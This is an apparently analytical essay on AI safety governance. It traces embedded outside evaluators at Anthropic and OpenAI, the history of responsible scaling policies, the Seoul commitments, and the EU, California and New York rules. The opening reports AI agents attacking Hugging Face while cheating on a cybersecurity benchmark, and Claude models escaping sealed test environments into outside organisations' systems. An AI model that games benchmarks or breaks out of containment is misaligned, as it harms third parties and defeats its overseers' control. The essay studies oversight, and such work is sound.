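The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Claude models had also escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and got into the systems of outside organisations. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could lead to actual self-proliferation. These cases were different, but in both an evaluation caused the kind of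 harm it was supposed to measure.

The attack also showed that external tests often came too late. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the worst risks depend on how well the company monitors the model during that time.

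Researchers had hoped for even earlier warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. If developers could predict dangerous abilities this way, they could change their plans before training. But some abilities appear only in larger models, which makes them much harder to predict.

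### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo and others proposed to remedy this by giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. METR had argued since at least January 2025 that testing before public release came too late. The opportunity to adopt the idea came with the Hugging Face attack. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord agreeing to independent assessments.

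Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, was awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group and Anthropic agreed to pay for the work itself. Tom's Guide describes an open letter from a group of evaluators who want anyone embedded in a company to have no other major commercial ties to it.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had also given METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what Anthropic thinks evaluators need, including expertise and independence, and rules out evaluators owning shares in the company they evaluate. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access. Only METR has reached the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

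OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. According to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work. Its terms are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic.

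| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share what they would tell a colleague, apart from set categories such as customer data | Open with pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can redact narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

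Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards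 exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is fairer than either side. He concludes that the partners are credible and their investigations worthwhile, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

Outsiders with deeper access can learn a lot but may be able to publish little of it, as an earlier METR project shows. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, under an arrangement that predated the embedded programme. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had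 a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Outsiders therefore can't easily check the estimate, which matters because it depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace under different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details could help other developers speed up too (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

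METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the access still led METR to a view that Anthropic's own testing had not produced: the models might already have crossed the threshold that the company had set as an early warning.

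## Responsible scaling policies: from a pitch to company rules

An early-warning threshold is useful only if the company has already decided what it will do when a model crosses it. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) sets out these decisions as if-then commitments that tie each capability to the safeguards it requires.

The idea's route from researchers to companies is unusually well documented. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies by May 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the most demanding promise in its policy, which had never forced it to pause.

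### What ARC Evals proposed

ARC Evals, the team now called METR, published its proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023. It lists five parts of a good policy. One of its examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon.

| Part | What it means for the bioweapons example |
|---|---|
| Limits | The developer states how much help with weapons would be more than its current protections can handle |
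| Protections | Users can't get the model to help, and nobody can steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Evaluation | The developer tests often enough to notice early signs of the ability |
| Response | If users could still get help, the developer doesn't deploy the model, even internally. If thieves could take the weights, it stops developing such models until its security improves |
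| Accountability | Outsiders can check whether the developer is keeping its promises, and it can't change them quietly or in a rush |

The conditional design was meant to win political support both from people who thought AI was extremely dangerous and from people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a pause that depended on test results, because they mainly disagreed about what the tests would find. ARC Evals did not expect voluntary promises to be enough and did not intend them to replace regulation.

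The proposal also had an escape clause. A company might continue scaling if it thought its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own scaling was no longer safe.

### One promise from Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic adopted its RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published the proposal. The policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic's existing models were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

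For self-copying, Anthropic listed a set of tasks and set the threshold at an overall success rate of 50 percent. A model that reached it would move from ASL-2 to ASL-3. Anthropic would then need much stronger security, and it could not release the model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. If its safeguards weren't ready, it would have to pause training of more powerful models until they were.

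The company also needed to avoid passing the limit between tests. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It planned to set its warning line low enough that a model at the line would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model just under the line would therefore be tested again at four times its effective compute, before it could reach six times.

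Anthropic had trouble doing this in practice. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods didn't allow confident predictions of that kind. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed margin and downgraded the self-copying limit to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require those safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the original limit was meant to provide some threshold while the company learned more about the threats. Anthropic had since decided that self-copying at that level didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards.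 The correction was reasonable, but it meant that one of the policy's first limits had lasted only 13 months.

### How the idea reached three companies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch" responsible scaling policies. He had three goals. The first was to get companies to work urgently on safeguards, since missing a public target would embarrass them. The second was to have them try out practices that governments could later require, and the third was to bring everyone closer to agreement about the risks and how to reduce them. He writes that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

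Other participants give a compatible account. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanks Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework, "which inspired our approach". An acknowledgement from the adopter is better evidence than a researcher's own claim. The self-copying limit also supports this account, because ARC Evals had specialised in testing that ability.

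But the researchers already had close ties to Anthropic. The company had let ARC Evals test Claude. Christiano and Jason Matheny of RAND were among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that would eventually choose most of the company's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The pitch to Anthropic therefore doesn't show that the researchers could have persuaded a company without such ties.

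In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues publicly proposed that developers delay or pause training after worrying test results. Four months later, Anthropic adopted a policy that included this idea. The full proposal for responsible scaling policies came out only after that, because most of the persuading happened in private.

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if the risk was high or lower.

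Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. It defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could become dangerous and described several grades of security, but it didn't yet commit to a particular grade for each capability. Allan Dafoe, who had founded GovAI before joining the company, was one of three people who signed the announcement.

Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and that they did so "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. Both companies had other reasons to act. Their staff had co-written the May 2023 paper, and the British government was asking companies for policies of this kind before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example probably helped, but it's hard to say how much.

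### What changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer make a good enough case that the model posed a low risk of helping a novice make biological or chemical weapons, though it hadn't shown that the model could do so.

The protections mainly targeted jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic's researchers built "constitutional classifiers", separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude writes, and block dangerous material. Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritized this work largely because of the RSP.

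Much of the remaining work was organisational. Staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked, and decide who should be exempt. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of the people involved had other priorities, but a public commitment with a senior officer responsible for it gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the RSP. He is unsure whether that resistance was worth the effort.

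Karnofsky is less positive about security. The RSP led Anthropic to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which slows the theft of model weights because they are very large files. For example, a thief could copy a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the company time to notice. Karnofsky thinks this was a good bet, and that the RSP helped Anthropic build a stronger security operation. But he worries that the focus on weights led the company to neglect many smaller improvements that protect against a wider range of threats.

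Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should prevent even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others had a lower standard in mind, which Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met even without the data limits. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the protections, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't place much trust in a standard that a company lowers shortly before having to meet it.

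Karnofsky isn't an independent judge of this. He had helped to invent the idea he was assessing, his wife had co-founded Anthropic, and he had worked there since January 2025, with the RSP as his main job. His criticisms are therefore more convincing than his praise. The classifiers exist, but the claim that Anthropic wouldn't have built such strong defences without the RSP rests mostly on his word.

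### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Karnofsky led the rewrite that removed this commitment. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic doesn't train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises a delay only in certain competitive situations |
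| Safeguards for more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry, alongside a less demanding plan for Anthropic |
| Targets | Set by what would make the risk low | Set by what is ambitious but achievable, in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

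The remaining promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it can too. Anthropic will rarely have either kind of evidence because companies keep their most advanced work secret, and it concedes in the policy that it will often be unable to tell whether these conditions hold.

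Karnofsky's first reason for the change was that Anthropic couldn't meet the next set of requirements. People at the company understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting its model weights from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be the same. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the highest level of security is "currently not possible". Because the goal was unachievable, Karnofsky says, staff could either pursue long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

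Karnofsky also thought the policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow its work. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

He doubted that one company pausing alone would help anyway, because rivals would carry on and the evidence would be too ambiguous to alarm governments. Anthropic gives biology as an example of this ambiguity. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. More thorough laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before the studies end.

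### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics say that Anthropic withdrew its promise just before it would have needed safeguards far more burdensome than those for ASL-3. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound to resist the Sirens. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

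Earlier revisions support the critics. Anthropic originally promised to define the safeguards for each level before its models reached the level below. It dropped a commitment of this kind in March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. But he says the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. In a later discussion, he added that he had seen few concrete examples of anyone relying on the promise.

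The documents from 2023 support each side in part. ARC Evals made readiness to pause one of the five parts of its proposal, and suggested an indefinite pause for the most extreme capabilities. Anthropic's announcement acknowledged that its levels "implicitly" required it to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Pausing was therefore central to the design, even if Karnofsky never expected it to happen. But the escape clause shows that the designers didn't want a cautious company to stop while its rivals continued.

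Anthropic did not use an escape clause of that kind, which would have required it to declare its own work unsafe. Karnofsky thinks such a declaration would have alarmed nobody and taught other companies that they could scrap inconvenient commitments. But other companies could learn the same lesson from the rewrite, which also let Anthropic avoid an embarrassing declaration.

His point about pressure is stronger, but it also supports other conclusions. Any rule with a severe penalty tempts people to decide it doesn't apply. The usual remedy is to have someone else decide, such as an outside auditor. Anthropic instead mostly removed the penalty and let its own executives keep deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

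GovAI's researchers were cautiously favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, concluding that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. They valued the new reports but noted that these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and they feared that other companies would use the change to excuse weakening their own policies.

The withdrawal is strong evidence against the claim that research produced a policy strong enough to stop a leading AI company. Karnofsky himself doesn't believe that any such company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. A more modest claim still stands: an achievable public target can get a company to build safeguards sooner or better than it otherwise would have. Governments have since begun to require companies to publish such policies, which was one of Karnofsky's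 original goals.

### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In early April it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought it should. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

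The July revision changed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of progress but progress from other sources had slowed by half, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives little reason to expect the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to detect.

In October METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, but it is measured against the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much to the research. Crossing the threshold would now have far milder consequences for Anthropic than under the old policy. The company would have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, and would have to delay only if it met one of the competitive conditions.

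The new system has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company met a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Karnofsky wanted ambitious but achievable targets like this one, though Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists ways its assessment of misaligned AI could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

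In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI. This was probably the part on automated research, since the article also describes criticism of Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The account is second-hand and needs confirmation.

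In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that same month that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a worrying model. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) quotes Amodei's promise that morning to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". This promise is close to the commitment Anthropic had deleted nine months earlier, but it has no thresholds or tests to show whether the company is keeping it.

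## From company policies to the Seoul commitments and to law

Anthropic could delete its promise to pause because no outsider could enforce it. By then, governments had been borrowing from responsible scaling policies for more than two years. They first asked companies to publish such policies, then got 16 companies to promise jointly to do so, and finally made it a legal duty in Europe and the United States. ARC Evals had treated stopping when safeguards aren't ready as an essential part of these policies, but that requirement is in the European rules and not in California's or New York's.

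### Britain asks for the policies

In September 2023 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Britain was about to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The request covered nine areas, including testing, the security of model weights and the labelling of AI-generated material. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on 27 October, and Inflection was a late addition.

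The same day, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out what a good policy might contain. Six of its nine areas came from the commitments companies had made at the White House in July. "Responsible capability scaling" was new and closely matched the proposal ARC Evals had published a month earlier.

| ARC Evals, 26 September 2023 | British paper, 27 October 2023 |
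|---|---|
| Limits | Set "risk thresholds" in advance |
| Protections | Promise specific safeguards for each threshold |
| Evaluation | Assess risks before developing or releasing a model, and keep monitoring |
| Response | Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready |
| Accountability | Make named people responsible and let outsiders verify |

The British paper also advised companies to define thresholds so precisely that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It said companies should warn customers that they might have to restrict access, and should tell the government when a model reached a threshold and again before releasing it.

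The government's document was milder than ARC Evals about stopping, since it only suggested that companies prepare to stop. The government called it a "potential menu" and said it was not mandatory policy.

The paper has no named authors, but some of its sources are known. The government wrote that it had drawn on research institutes, companies and civil society, and had worked with them throughout. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says it contributed to the paper and reviewed parts of it. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* describes staff on loan to the technology department and memos to British officials, though it doesn't connect either with this paper. GovAI had also surveyed experts from companies, universities and civil society on 50 possible practices for AI developers, found strong agreement on many of them, and shared the results with British officials.

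There is good evidence that researchers helped to write the menu, and the section on scaling matches ARC Evals' five parts closely enough to suggest that it came from them. Anthropic could also have been the source of that section, since it had published its own policy in September and was in contact with the government. But Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the framework, so the idea came from the same researchers either way.

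Researchers deserve less credit for the summit itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British-led summit to a 2018 House of Lords committee, which wanted one on AI ethics by the end of 2019. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI urged the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to lead a summit on governing AI. Ritchie and Anderljung both worked at GovAI, so they had no reason to play down researchers' role.

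### What the companies answered

The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described "several" companies as already putting responsible capability scaling into action. An independent review of the six answers published on 27 October found that only Anthropic had published a policy for it.

The reviewers, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared each answer with 42 practices in the British paper. A company got two points for clearly meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for not meeting it.

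| Company | Score | Policy on responsible capability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Announced, not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Not published |
| Meta | 48% | Not published |

These scores measure what the companies wrote rather than what they did. A company whose answers were so vague that it might have met every practice would have scored 50 percent, ahead of Meta. Anthropic lost points for apparently misreading a question about training data. The reviewers also treated the menu as a list of best practices for every company, which the government had been careful not to do. But the differences between the companies are too large to be explained by these problems alone, and the column on scaling policies doesn't depend on the scoring.

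The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to the development of human-level AI, was harsher. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares called most of the government's requests "fine asks" but complained that independent risk assessments were missing. The British paper did recommend outside testing of models, but his complaint makes sense if he meant that someone other than the company should judge the overall risk, which none of the nine areas clearly required. He thought none of the companies' policies was close to adequate, and in the comments he gave every company an F, though some "a much higher F" than others.

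In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the British government, Anthropic wrote that "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy was the commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. This is relevant to the later dispute over whether Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky may never have seen a voluntary pause as a core goal, but Anthropic emphasized it to a government that was deciding what to ask of the whole industry.

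OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already begun work on their policies, so the request probably affected the timing more than the decision to have them. But it made it easy to see which companies lacked a policy, and gave Britain a basis for asking for more at the next summit.

### The promise made in Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted that summit in Seoul, and on 21 May 2024 they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 companies that signed were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined later. Zhipu is Chinese, but the Chinese government didn't sign the declaration that other governments made at the summit.

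Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to cover eight points.

| Clause | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close each model is |
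| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds |
| IV | Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold, and don't develop or deploy it at all if safeguards can't keep the risks below it |
| V | Keep improving their ability to do all this |
| VI | Give people in the company the responsibility and resources for it |
| VII | Tell the public how they are carrying out the promises, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information |
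| VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved in judging the risks and the framework, if they are involved at all |

The structure of the commitments comes from the companies that already had policies. Three of the 16 companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments drew on these three policies. Google DeepMind had published its policy only four days before the announcement.

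Clause IV is much stronger than the British menu. Within seven months, "prepare to pause" had become a promise not to develop or deploy a model, accepted by companies from six countries. Clause IV also lacks ARC Evals' exception for a company whose rivals are pressing ahead.

The other clauses help explain why companies were willing to sign. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has reached one. A company that doesn't want to stop can set the threshold very high or conclude that its safeguards are good enough. The commitments also let companies change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. No government or independent body is responsible for checking whether a company has broken clause IV.

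### Who kept it

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. By March 2025, METR had found frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published one, but IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not.

The timing suggests that the promise had an effect. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still had no such policy more than a year after Britain first asked, but all three published one in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which was the deadline. xAI had published only a draft by then. It said it would finish within three months and took about six.

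SaferAI's best rating of the frameworks, cited by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, was 35 percent for Anthropic, and it came after the Seoul deadline. A company could therefore satisfy the most visible part of the promise by publishing a framework that graders considered weak.

Companies also treated the promise to stop differently. Meta said in its first framework that it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable certain catastrophes if it couldn't reduce the risk enough. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has promised a delay only in certain competitive situations, which is hard to reconcile with clause IV. Anthropic published its reasons, as the commitments require of a company that changes its approach, but clause IV never had much force if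 publishing reasons is enough to excuse a company from it.

### From promise to law

Britain, which had done the most to spread the idea, didn't put it into law. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that a planned bill would make the existing voluntary commitments legally binding. A year after the election, Ritchie and colleagues noted that the government still hadn't kept its promise, and suggested that it feared losing foreign investment. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill.

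The European Union legislated first. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts finished that July after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they are obeying the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

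That chapter is the legal text closest to the original proposal. A developer that signs must write a framework, define in advance the levels of risk it will accept, and test its models against them. It may continue developing or selling a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. As under the Seoul commitments, the developer defines what is acceptable, but the EU's AI Office receives the framework and can challenge it. The Act also lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or recall a model, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

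As with the chip controls, researchers who had developed the ideas helped write the code. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who was first author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the working group on how companies should manage risk internally. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who had warned of catastrophic risks from AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires less. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above a compute threshold. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define dangerous capabilities, test for them, apply safeguards, protect model weights and use outside assessors. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish certain employees who warn of catastrophic danger.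 The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

But SB 53 doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk or specify what a developer has to do when its safeguards fall short. If a developer's framework doesn't include a promise to stop, the law doesn't require the developer to stop.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

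| Text | Who sets the limit | Outside check | When safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' proposal, September 2023 | The company | Outsiders can verify that it keeps its promises | It stops deploying or developing the model |
| British paper, October 2023 | The company, after consulting others | Recommended | It has prepared to pause |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company, with advice from governments | It explains whether outsiders are involved | It doesn't develop or deploy the model |
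| EU code, July 2025 | The company, subject to challenge by the AI Office | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | It proceeds only once the risk is acceptable |
| SB 53, September 2025 | The company | It explains how it uses outside assessors | It follows whatever its own framework says |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The company | Similar to California | Similar to California |

Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, requires audits starting in 2028. An earlier version of California's bill had also required yearly audits by outsiders, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

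The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was a return to voluntary promises. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed with President Trump to have internal controls and outside auditors. The outside auditors go beyond what SB 53 requires, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

The EU's duties took effect just over 22 months after ARC Evals' proposal, and California's governor signed SB 53 two years and three days after it. That is fast for legislation, though American legislators adopted the easier half of the idea.

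### Did company policies set a floor or a ceiling?

In 2023 Karnofsky hoped that if politicians came to care enough about AI risk, they would treat company policies as a "floor" and build stricter rules on top. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that having something like a responsible scaling policy is now a large part of the most promising laws, but that no law has come close to requiring especially ambitious safeguards or a pause. He concludes that, in the present political climate, it is much easier for a law to require what developers already do than what none of them does yet. Officials he has dealt with care a great deal about whether a safety measure is feasible without slowing the industry down.

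SB 53 fits this account well. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before the governor signed it, saying the requirements would largely formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers were already doing. A dozen companies had published safety frameworks, so opponents couldn't plausibly claim that publishing one was impossible.

The account also explains what legislators left out. Companies had promised, in Seoul and in some of their own policies, to stop if their safeguards weren't ready, but none had shown that it could pause for long for that reason. If promises alone had persuaded legislators, clause IV of the Seoul commitments should have made New York's ban easier to pass. Legislators most easily passed requirements for practices that companies had already carried out.

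Karnofsky's account fits Europe less well. Under the EU code, developers must not proceed while a model's risk is unacceptable, and the Act behind it gives the Commission the power to recall the model. We don't yet know how strictly the Commission will use that power. Still, a duty to stop can become part of binding rules, at least where a legislature has already decided to regulate the industry and leaves experts to fill in the details.

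Critics worried from the start that voluntary policies would weaken laws. A commenter on Soares's review, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, accepted that governments find it easier to require what industry already does. But the commenter feared that laws would copy the wrong principle from responsible scaling policies, which let a company continue until its tests show danger. The commenter wanted developers to have to show that a model was safe before continuing, as companies do in other high-risk industries, and wondered whether lobbying for a stricter law would have been a better use of the effort spent on company policies.

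The drafting history gives this objection some support. Politicians in both California and New York considered going further before passing laws built around documents that companies write for themselves. A year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed another California bill, SB 1047, that would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Once companies had frameworks, requiring them to publish and follow those frameworks was an obvious compromise for a governor who wanted to sign a bill.

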